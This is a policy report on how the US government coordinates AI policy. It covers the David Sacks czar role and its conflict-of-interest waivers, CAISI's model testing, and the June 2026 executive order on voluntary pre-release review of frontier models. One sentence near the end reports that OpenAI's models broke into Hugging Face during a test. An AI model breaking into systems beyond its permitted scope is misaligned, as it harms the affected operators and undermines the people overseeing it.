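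The AI office has the weakest legal position. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the director of OSTP appoints the office's head. The office provides administrative support to two committees, answers questions about federal AI activities, and conducts public outreach. One of those committees, made up of agency representatives, proposes a coordinated AI research budget to OMB each year, but the office has no power to review agencies' budget requests. None of its listed duties involves supervising AI companies.

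OSTP set up the office in January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term. Its founding director, Lynne Parker, was also the deputy US chief technology officer, according to FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House*. The law still requires an office, and the wider Initiative does not expire until the start of 2031. It is unclear whether the office still functions as a separate unit with its own staff.

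A statute can keep an office in existence without making anyone use it, and presidents have gone elsewhere for leadership on AI. Biden's 2023 executive order created a White House AI Council under a deputy chief of staff, and Trump later relied on David Sacks and then Clayton.

### How budget review works

Budget review is the main lever of an official who can't give agencies orders. The drug director can't tell the Coast Guard where to send its ships, but can influence how much money the Coast Guard requests for drug patrols. The current law sets out the process in some detail:

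1. By 1 July each year, the director sends agencies funding recommendations for the next budget and the four years after it.
2. Each agency sends its proposed drug budget to the director at the same time as to its own superiors, before anything goes to OMB.
3. The director either confirms that the request is adequate or writes back with the funding and programmes that would make it so.
4. An agency that gets such a letter must include those items in its submission to OMB. It must also explain how the changes would affect its other work, and Congress later gets a copy of the explanation.
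5. The director checks the submission to OMB and either certifies or "decertifies" it. Congress gets the decision in writing, along with the director's original recommendations.
6. OMB and the president decide what to request from Congress, and Congress decides what to fund.

The early steps matter because a budget is much easier to change before a department has settled its priorities. Without the fifth step, Congress might see only the president's final request and never learn that the drug director thought it was too low.

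Others still make the final decision, and OMB can remove whatever the director persuaded an agency to add. The director of national intelligence has a stronger power, at least on paper, because the U.S. Code lets that official "develop and determine" a consolidated intelligence budget after hearing from the agencies.

### Whether agencies changed their budgets

GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) provides the most detailed evidence, following four agencies through the fiscal 1999 budget. The figures below are in millions of dollars and cover only the agencies' drug programmes.

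| Agency | Fiscal 1998 budget | Summer request | Autumn request | President's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | about 1,200 | about 1,400 | about 1,300 | about 1,250 |
| Customs Service | 606 | 844 | 773 | 673 |
| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | about 1,300 | about 1,650 | about 1,400, later raised by 192 | about 1,360 |
| Pentagon | 848 | not required | 809 | 883 |

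The Drug Enforcement Administration and Customs both requested less money in the autumn than in the summer, although the drug office had asked for more for several of their programmes. The office certified their budgets anyway, because it judged that the core programmes still had enough.

The health department was more responsive to pressure. Its autumn budget left out the treatment changes the drug office wanted, so the office drafted a letter refusing to certify it. After two meetings the department added about $192 million, which its officials described as an unusual concession, and the office certified the budget about a week later. OMB then kept the extra money for treatment but made cuts elsewhere in the same agency. The drug office had changed what the money was for much more than it had changed the total.

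The Pentagon's budget was the only one to lose certification. The drug director asked the Pentagon to add $141 million. The law already required departments to comply with the director's recommendations, but the defence secretary refused, saying that the request was excessive and that Congress had not yet authorised some of the work. The director decertified the budget in November 1997 and appealed to OMB and the president. By late December the Pentagon had accepted about $75 million in increases, roughly half the director's request.

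GAO concluded that certification had not raised the proposed budgets of three of the four agencies. The Pentagon case is better evidence of influence, but the director might have won the same money without certification, just by appealing to the president. The director still needed the president's support, even though the law required the Pentagon to comply.

By 2011, the office had still decertified only one budget, the Pentagon's, according to GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011). The office's staff said the power was valuable as a threat, and the health department's concession supports that view. However, decertifications would also be rare if the office set a low standard or avoided fights.

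GAO also questioned officials at six agencies in 2011. Five said the process was at least somewhat effective at identifying priorities. But five also said that the drug office's guidance was only one influence on their budgets, mostly because their own departments or OMB made the decisions. Four complained that the guidance came too late, sometimes after an agency had finished the first draft of its budget. These opinions from a few officials are weaker evidence than the 1999 figures, but are consistent with them.

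Staff shortages have also limited the process. GAO's *Drug Control* (1993) found that the office had too few people to review budgets at every level the original law required. The office had also threatened to hold up the health department's drug surveys to get what it wanted, which GAO considered inappropriate. GAO still recommended that Congress renew the office, because someone had to coordinate the work.

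Budget review seems to have shifted small amounts of money, mainly when the director was willing to escalate a dispute. Whether this reduced drug use is much harder to tell. In 1993 GAO found that the office couldn't measure the effectiveness of its own strategy. According to GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2025), overdose deaths exceeded 100,000 a year from 2021 to 2023, then fell to about 80,000 in 2024. Too many other things affect those numbers to credit or blame a coordinating office.

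The same power would probably do less for frontier AI. A coordinator could use it to make the Commerce Department request more money for testing models, which would help if the main problem were a lack of testers. But it would not let anyone force an unwilling company to hand over a model, because budget review gives agencies no new powers over the public. An official who supervises developers directly, such as the assistant secretary for AI security that the FRONTIER Act proposes, would need a different kind of law.

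### The dispute over informal czars

Presidents often ask someone they trust to coordinate an issue without seeking a statute. Scholars disagree about whether this is sensible management or a way to bypass Congress.

The case for informal czars rests on speed and access. A president can appoint one in a day and change the job as the problem changes. Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos, in *Czars in the White House* (2015), treat czars as a management tool for dealing with partisan deadlock and a complicated bureaucracy.

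Senate confirmation can be much slower. Trump named Sara Carter as drug czar in March 2025, but the Senate did not vote until January 2026 (Barron, 2026, *Trump Drug Czar Sara Carter Confirmed by Senate*). Such delays can affect an office's work. In 2009 the drug office held back its budget guidance until June because its new director had only been confirmed in May, and two of the six agencies GAO later questioned said the guidance came too late.

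Access matters because agencies are more likely to listen to someone who speaks for the president. The drug director's fight with the Pentagon suggests that this is true of statutory coordinators as well. An informal czar with the president's full support may therefore achieve more than a confirmed official whom the president ignores, but the czar's influence can disappear as soon as the president loses interest.

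Critics worry more about czars who succeed. In February 2009 Senator Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, complained to President Obama that White House czars answered to almost nobody but the president. *The President's Czars* (2012), by Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell, develops this objection, arguing that such posts undermine Congress and the Constitution. The book reserves the word "czar" for officials who make final decisions without Senate confirmation, so the drug director would not count.

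One practical difference is that the drug director has a legal duty to appear before Congress, while presidents of both parties have claimed that Congress can't force their close advisers to testify. Federal trial judges rejected that claim in 2008 and 2019, but the Supreme Court has never settled it.

Senate confirmation is a real but limited check on the president's appointments. At Carter's hearing, Democrats questioned her lack of experience in government, public health and law enforcement, but the Senate approved her 52 to 48, with only one Republican voting against her. A president can also postpone a vote by naming an acting official, as Trump did with Kirsten Davies at the cyber office in November 2026.

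### The Appointments Clause

The legal version of the objection relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, under which the president nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers without Senate confirmation. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), it confirmed that an officer must also hold a continuing position.

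A czar who only gives advice therefore does not violate the Appointments Clause. One who issued binding orders to agencies or companies would probably need a post created by Congress and an appointment that satisfied the clause. The case is harder when agencies always follow the czar's advice. Defenders can argue that the agency head still signs the decision and is legally responsible for it. Critics answer that the signature means little if the czar has already decided.

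The defenders would probably win in court. A company challenging a decision would have to point to an official act, usually one issued in the name of someone with the legal authority to take it. The company would have difficulty proving that the official had merely obeyed a White House adviser, and the president is allowed to pass on instructions through advisers anyway. The critics' complaint is stronger as an argument about accountability, because Congress and the public may not be able to find out who made the decision.

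Congress can respond by refusing to pay for a post. In April 2011 it used a spending law to cut off money for four czar positions, including those for health reform and climate change. Obama signed the law but said he would not let that provision stop him from getting advice. By then, the four czars had left or moved to other posts.

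## David Sacks as AI czar, 2024 to 2026

President Biden divided the work on AI among many officials. His October 2023 executive order gave tasks to departments throughout the government, and the White House AI Council, led by Bruce Reed, kept track of them. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity, served as special adviser on AI. The order also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require some developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department.

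Under Biden, the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and military policy, led most of the policy work that mattered, according to Dean Ball in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Ball later worked on AI at Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy. Former staff told him that the office had about 150 people under Biden. It had 25 or 30 when he left in August 2025.

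On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It told three officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that stood in the way of American AI "dominance". The three were the president's science adviser, the national security adviser and David Sacks, whose formal title was "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto". They also had 180 days to produce an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). But the order left it to the heads of agencies to repeal their own earlier measures, so Sacks could not make anyone comply.

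### A part-time post

Trump announced Sacks as "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Sacks was an early PayPal executive who later founded an investment firm, Craft Ventures, and became a co-host of *All-In*, a podcast by tech investors. He was also one of Trump's most prominent fundraisers in Silicon Valley (Fortune, 2024). A dinner at his San Francisco house raised $12 million for the campaign, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025).

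Sacks agreed to serve on the condition that he could keep working at Craft. The White House therefore made him an unpaid special government employee, a temporary official who may hold an outside job. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited press reports that the administration had planned a bigger role and scaled it back because Sacks would not leave the firm. She also quoted his plan to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley.

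### Access to the president

Sacks was influential mainly because he could make his case to Trump in person. In July 2025 he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to the Oval Office to argue against the ban on selling the company's chips to China. Sacks had been telling colleagues that the ban helped Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. Trump cleared the sales before the meeting ended, according to the Times.

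Two months earlier, Sacks had negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China would get access to the chips. This deal and the decision on China are the clearest cases of Sacks's personal influence, although much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, and other people were involved in both. Trump made the decision on China, and Nvidia told the Times that its main contact on foreign sales was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

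Despite his access, Sacks had to argue several times for an order against state AI laws, and the White House shelved the idea before Trump signed one in December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same thing, so the order should not be credited to Sacks alone.

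### Who wrote the AI Action Plan

The administration's main statement of AI policy has three official authors: Sacks, OSTP director Michael Kratsios, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists all three as authors. OSTP did most of the drafting, and Ball told Lawfare that leading that work was a large part of the job he was offered there.

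Ball "held the pen", meaning he settled the wording when agencies' comments conflicted. He had a nearly final text by late April and spent the next two and a half months winning agencies over. Each agency saw only the parts that concerned it until the last minute, because Ball wanted to avoid leaks and a long argument in which the entire government commented on everything. Offices inside the White House got the full text about a month before publication.

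The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline. The plan starts from the premise that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. It makes more than 90 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. One is for the intelligence agencies to monitor what Chinese frontier labs can do.

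Agencies could act on all of this with their existing money and legal powers. They could also decline, because the plan contained no "shalls", as Ball put it. It also put no new duty on frontier developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who worries a great deal about AI risk, reviewed it largely favourably in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. His main complaint was that its provisions were too weak to achieve their goals.

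Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz investor, was the senior policy adviser for AI at OSTP. He and Sacks were the main architects of the administration's wider AI agenda, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and they worked together on overriding state AI laws. Kratsios had the formal responsibility. He answered senators' questions about the plan at a September 2025 hearing, *AI've Got a Plan* (U.S. Senate, 2025), and was the only witness when the House Science Committee (2026) examined the plan's progress in January.

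These accounts suggest a rough division of labour in which Sacks dealt with the president and the industry, OSTP produced the documents, and Kratsios defended them in Congress. It's hard to say how much of the plan's content came from Sacks. The plan clearly reflects his general outlook, but Kratsios, Krishnan and Ball largely shared that outlook.

### The conflict-of-interest rules

The main federal law on conflicts of interest applies to special government employees as well as to permanent staff. The rules work as follows:

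1. An official commits a crime by taking part "personally and substantially" in a government matter that the official knows will directly and predictably affect his or her own finances.
2. The official can avoid this by staying out of the matter or by selling the investment.
3. Alternatively, the appointing agency can waive the ban in writing if it finds that the investment is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. It consults the Office of Government Ethics where practicable, but makes the decision itself.
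4. A special government employee may be expected to serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period.

The time limit justifies the looser rules for special government employees. For example, a private employer can keep paying them for time spent on government work, which would normally be illegal for a permanent official. That is sensible for a scientist who spends ten days a year on an advisory panel. The Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates officials' ties to business, gives such panels as its example of what the status is for, and criticises using it for a job as broad as Sacks's.

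Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, of which at least $85 million belonged to him personally. They also sold, or began to sell, stakes in AI companies including Meta, Amazon and xAI. In March 2025 the White House gave him two waivers for the remaining holdings, one for crypto and one for AI.

The Lever, an investigative news site, slightly overstated the scope of the crypto waiver by calling it "blanket". The passage it quotes covers "particular matters of general applicability", such as rules for a whole industry, but not matters such as a contract with one company. A chart from the Biden White House (2023) shows a similar limit on Andy Slavitt, a temporary adviser on Covid-19, who could work on matters that affected his investment firms but not on those in which the firms were a party. Sacks was unusual in how many investments he kept while shaping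 policy for the industries they were in.

The 130-day limit was harder to check. A normal working year has about 260 days, so Sacks's plan to split his time equally would have used up the whole allowance. A day counts if the official does more than trivial work, wherever he does it, so a few long calls from California could have put him over. In a letter, Senator Warren and seven other Democratic and independent members of Congress calculated that Sacks would have reached the limit on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day (Senator Warren's office, 2025). The White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar, but it had not published the number.

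Sacks stayed until March 2026, fourteen months after the inauguration. He may still have kept to the limit on days served, because he did not serve them consecutively, according to The Daily Signal, and each day drops out of the count after a year. But nobody outside the government could confirm that he had.

### The dispute over Sacks's investments

In November 2025 the Times reported that Sacks, directly or through Craft, still had 708 tech investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings listed 438 of those companies as software or hardware makers, although they advertised AI products or had AI in their names. The White House said this was because many of them did not yet use AI materially in their core business, though it expected many eventually would.

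The White House also said that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, over 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest. Both figures could be accurate, because the Times counted every company with a connection to AI, while the White House counted only the holdings it considered potential conflicts. Neither figure shows how much money was at stake. The public filings omit the value of the remaining investments and the dates of the sales, so outsiders can't work out whether Sacks made or lost money from his time in government.

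The Times's most concrete example is Craft's 7.8% stake in BitGo, a company that provides services to issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a constant price). The stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks backed a stablecoin law that passed in July 2025, and BitGo promptly advertised that its service fit the new rules. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, replied that the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That may be true, but BitGo could still benefit from a law that doesn't single it out.

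The podcast *All-In* also caused trouble over the July event at which Trump presented the Action Plan. It was going to host the event, and it asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, insisted on a co-host. Hoffman said the reception never took place and that *All-In* lost money on the event.

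Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks answered on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the ethics office had approved his waivers. Warren had asked the office in May whether it supported the crypto waiver, because the waiver said only that the White House had consulted the office. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director about a month before the waiver.

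None of this shows that Sacks gave advice to make money. He probably would have favoured light regulation and more chip exports without owning any of these companies. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist and a fierce critic of the tech industry, told NPR that Sacks's judgment worried him more than the conflicts did. But conflict-of-interest rules exist so that the public doesn't have to guess at an official's motives, and the public still had to guess at Sacks's. Senate-confirmed officials have to do more to reassure people. In agreements published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, nominees promise to certify within 90 days that they have kept their commitments, and not to change the terms without the office's approval.

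### Influence after the job ended

Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee was over, Reuters reported. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can make recommendations but can't enforce them. Its members include Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. A senior adviser to Trump said Sacks would "always be his crypto and AI czar", according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*.

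The case for Sacks is that he got things done. In about a year, the administration discarded Biden's AI policy, published a plan almost on schedule, loosened chip export controls and challenged state AI laws, and AI companies welcomed most of it. But OSTP deserves much of the credit for the plan, and the alarm over the Emirates deal suggests that policy was less unified than it looked.

Events after he left are better evidence that he had kept AI policy coordinated. By June, Axios found Lutnick, Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, all taking part in AI policy, while Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, clashed over the Treasury's role. Krishnan was about to leave as well. But the job had also become harder, because Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, had raised fears for the security of the financial system, which gave the Treasury a reason to get involved.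 Sacks might have struggled to keep control of AI policy in that situation too.

Sacks remained influential. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews of frontier models after Sacks and industry leaders objected. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* that Sacks was still talking to Trump in September and arguing for light regulation. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listens to many experts and that his openness to tech leaders had helped widen America's lead.

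This informal advice left outsiders very little to examine. While Sacks was czar, his critics could read his waivers and ask how many days he had worked. Requiring Senate confirmation would have given them more information during those fourteen months, but it would not have covered his calls to Trump after he left.

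## Testing models before release: CAISI and the June 2026 executive order

In May 2026, two months after leaving his post as AI czar, David Sacks helped stop an executive order on testing frontier models before release. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. It gave the NSA the leading role, although the Commerce Department already had a civilian office, CAISI, that tested models for some of the same dangers.

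There are good arguments for both kinds of office. The NSA breaks into foreign computers and defends American ones, so it is well placed to judge whether a model's hacking skills would matter in a real attack. It can also handle results that are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for hacking a bank. A civilian office can publish its methods so that outside researchers can find mistakes in them. It can also more easily test for dangers outside the NSA's field, such as help with biological weapons. And some companies may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an agency that might want to use it for spying.

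### CAISI's agreements and tests

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. It put the office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. Anthropic and OpenAI signed early agreements giving NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

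Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The work changed less than his complaint suggests, since CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models and to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, a task closer to trade diplomacy than to testing.

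Fortune (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, including some of unreleased models. That week the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Later that month, the department removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

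CAISI's best-known public reports are about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI published one in September 2025 and another, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. NIST describes V4 Pro as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and test it. CAISI could therefore test it without the developer's permission, which it needs for an unreleased American model.

The office is small for this job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 budget at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. Its British equivalent has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But neither the developers nor the rest of the government is legally required to act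 on its findings.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the tests have achieved. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that CAISI contributed less, but CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish.

### Three directors in four months

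In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop that the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting director.

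In June the White House also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and OSTP director Michael Kratsios on 26 June. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. In August Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department about CAISI's unstable leadership. Khanna (2026) also cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered the manipulation of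 content, which he considered a serious gap.

The risk of helping attackers can justify delaying a report or removing details from it, but it doesn't explain why CAISI should stop publishing altogether. CAISI's DeepSeek reports seem to have served the administration's own aim of keeping customers away from Chinese models.

Some of CAISI's work still reached the public through a private partner. In October, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released a chemistry test it had built with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right. When models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they usually still answered it.

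By then the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in keeping with Trump's preferred term for AI.

### The bill to write CAISI into law

No statute requires CAISI to exist, so an administration can rename it, shrink it or close it without asking Congress. On 18 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill to change this, with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

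The text that the committee took up, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give CAISI a list of duties in law and a right to take part in White House discussions of AI policy. Its director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. This would make the office harder to leave out of decisions, but several limits would remain:

- Developers would still take part voluntarily, and the office would have no power to make or enforce rules.
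- The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and could not publish information from a developer without its consent.
- Governments could not use information that a developer had shared with the office to regulate the related activity.
- The law would expire after five years.

The ban on using shared information for regulation would probably encourage companies to share more, since officials couldn't use it against them. But if a company gave CAISI evidence that its own model was dangerous, officials might need to find the same evidence elsewhere before they could act on it. The bill would also leave the choice of director to the Commerce Department, and it doesn't protect a director from the kind of dismissal Burns faced.

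The main dispute in committee was over money. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year, though Congress could later provide less. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A House rule prevented the bill from exceeding $20 million, according to Transformer. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the cap of 15 on technical experts the office could hire at higher salaries. Committee chairman Brian Babin promised to keep working on the funding.

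The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte then told an industry conference that Congress could combine it with related bills for a vote in December, Saxena reports. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will expire and supporters will have to start again.

Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) or State, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The bill would allow a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, but only to another part of Commerce. Moving it to the Pentagon would sacrifice some of the openness of a civilian office. The Energy Department might be a better compromise, since it has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI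 companies.

### How Mythos changed the White House's view

Testing became urgent for the White House in April 2026 because officials worried about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to attack computer systems. A model that quickly finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. If banks and hospitals can use the model before criminals can, they have some time to find and fix their own weaknesses.

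On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned bank chiefs to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that Bessent was especially worried about the systems that move payments between banks. Bessent later called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy".

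Ten days after the bank meeting, Bessent joined the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the time, the government was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to call the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes the meeting as a possible sign of better relations. Axios reported in June that Wiles had rarely dealt with AI policy day to day, but that Bessent's warnings about the financial sector persuaded her to help reopen communication with the company.

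Bessent's role grew partly because he thought others were too slow. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over the early response to Mythos, in which Bessent complained about the pace of the White House's cyber office. Cairncross, who led that office, had the more obvious claim to the job, since Congress created his post to coordinate cybersecurity. But the law gave him few powers, while Bessent had a large department, close ties to the banks and access to Wiles.

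The administration considered some strong measures, but none became compulsory. In early May the cyber office was working on a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Other officials wanted early access to all new models, without a power to block their release. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, went further in public, comparing the planned process to drug approval. These measures would have been a large change for an administration whose 2025 Action Plan had put no new duties on frontier developers.

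### The May draft

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office to watch. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the event after Sacks, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others campaigned against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China.

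Tech billionaires probably influenced the timing of the executive order, but Trump may not have needed much persuading. The headline of Kahn's (2026) article is *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that he was "not keen" on the draft himself.

The order that Trump signed twelve days later was nearly identical. The main known change cut the period for government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured this change and kept the framework voluntary when some officials wanted to make it mandatory. The shorter period is his clearest achievement, because the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Lennett.

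Shortening the review from 90 days to 30 gives testers less time to discover what a model can do, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. But companies can refuse to take part, and more of them will probably agree to the shorter delay. The 30-day review would be more useful if all the leading developers accepted it and would have avoided the longer one.

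### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The central part of the White House order sets up a process with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how well models can hack. They consult the chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, as well as the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department through NIST.
2. They also work out how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA.
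3. A developer that wants to know whether its model is covered can ask the government.
4. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to help organisations such as power companies and banks strengthen their defences.

The order is slightly unclear about what the NSA's director determines. The phrase "such a determination" could mean either the general threshold or the decision about a particular model. Lennett reads the order as giving the NSA the decisions about models. On either reading, the other agencies only have to be consulted, so the NSA has the most important role in deciding which models receive special attention.

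The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may come before release to the public, so the whole process could take longer than a month. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could offer a week or nothing. The order also has no provision for what happens if testers conclude that a model is too dangerous to release.

Another part of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. It coordinates searches for flaws so that teams don't duplicate work, and checks whether reported flaws are real. It then helps to decide which flaws to repair first and to distribute the repairs. The clearinghouse could be useful even if no developer submitted a model for testing, because AI will find flaws in old software either way.

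Giving this job to the Treasury made sense if the main danger was to banks. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the choice as recognition of Bessent's work with the industry. But CSIS questions why the agencies with most of the government's cyber expertise have only consulting roles in the clearinghouse. Funding was also uncertain, since the order relies on existing funds and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

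Officials can't use the order's section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. They can still use their powers under other laws, and in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most capable models.

The order's legal basis is thin. Trump relied on his general authority under the Constitution and federal law, without naming a statute that covers AI testing. The order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer that objected to the "covered" label could not sue under the order alone. A later president could quickly revoke the entire arrangement.

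### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

Transformer reports that by July the administration had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. CAISI played only a marginal part in the decision. The June order does not give the government the power to delay or approve a model, so OpenAI could presumably have refused to wait unless officials used another law. But a company that refuses risks a dispute with a government that can restrict its exports and cancel its contracts. Officials therefore achieved much of what a licensing system would, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a good licensing law would include.

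Agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary testing framework. On 3 August, a White House official said they had met the deadline but declined to describe the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House went over the framework with invited companies on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the document, and the companies it had not invited knew little about it.

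People briefed on those meetings described parts of the framework to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, it limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. The White House encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release because early versions may behave differently from the final product.

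Excluding open models leaves a large gap. The government can't withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so testing before release would be more valuable for open models than for closed ones. But a voluntary American scheme would have done little about the strongest open models, which come from China. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never suited to models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

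The framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on harm that a model causes before its release, sources told Axios (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). This gap became obvious after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. Companies had commented on an earlier draft of the framework, but they could not scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting, so some were working largely from memory.

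### Secret rules and voluntary promises

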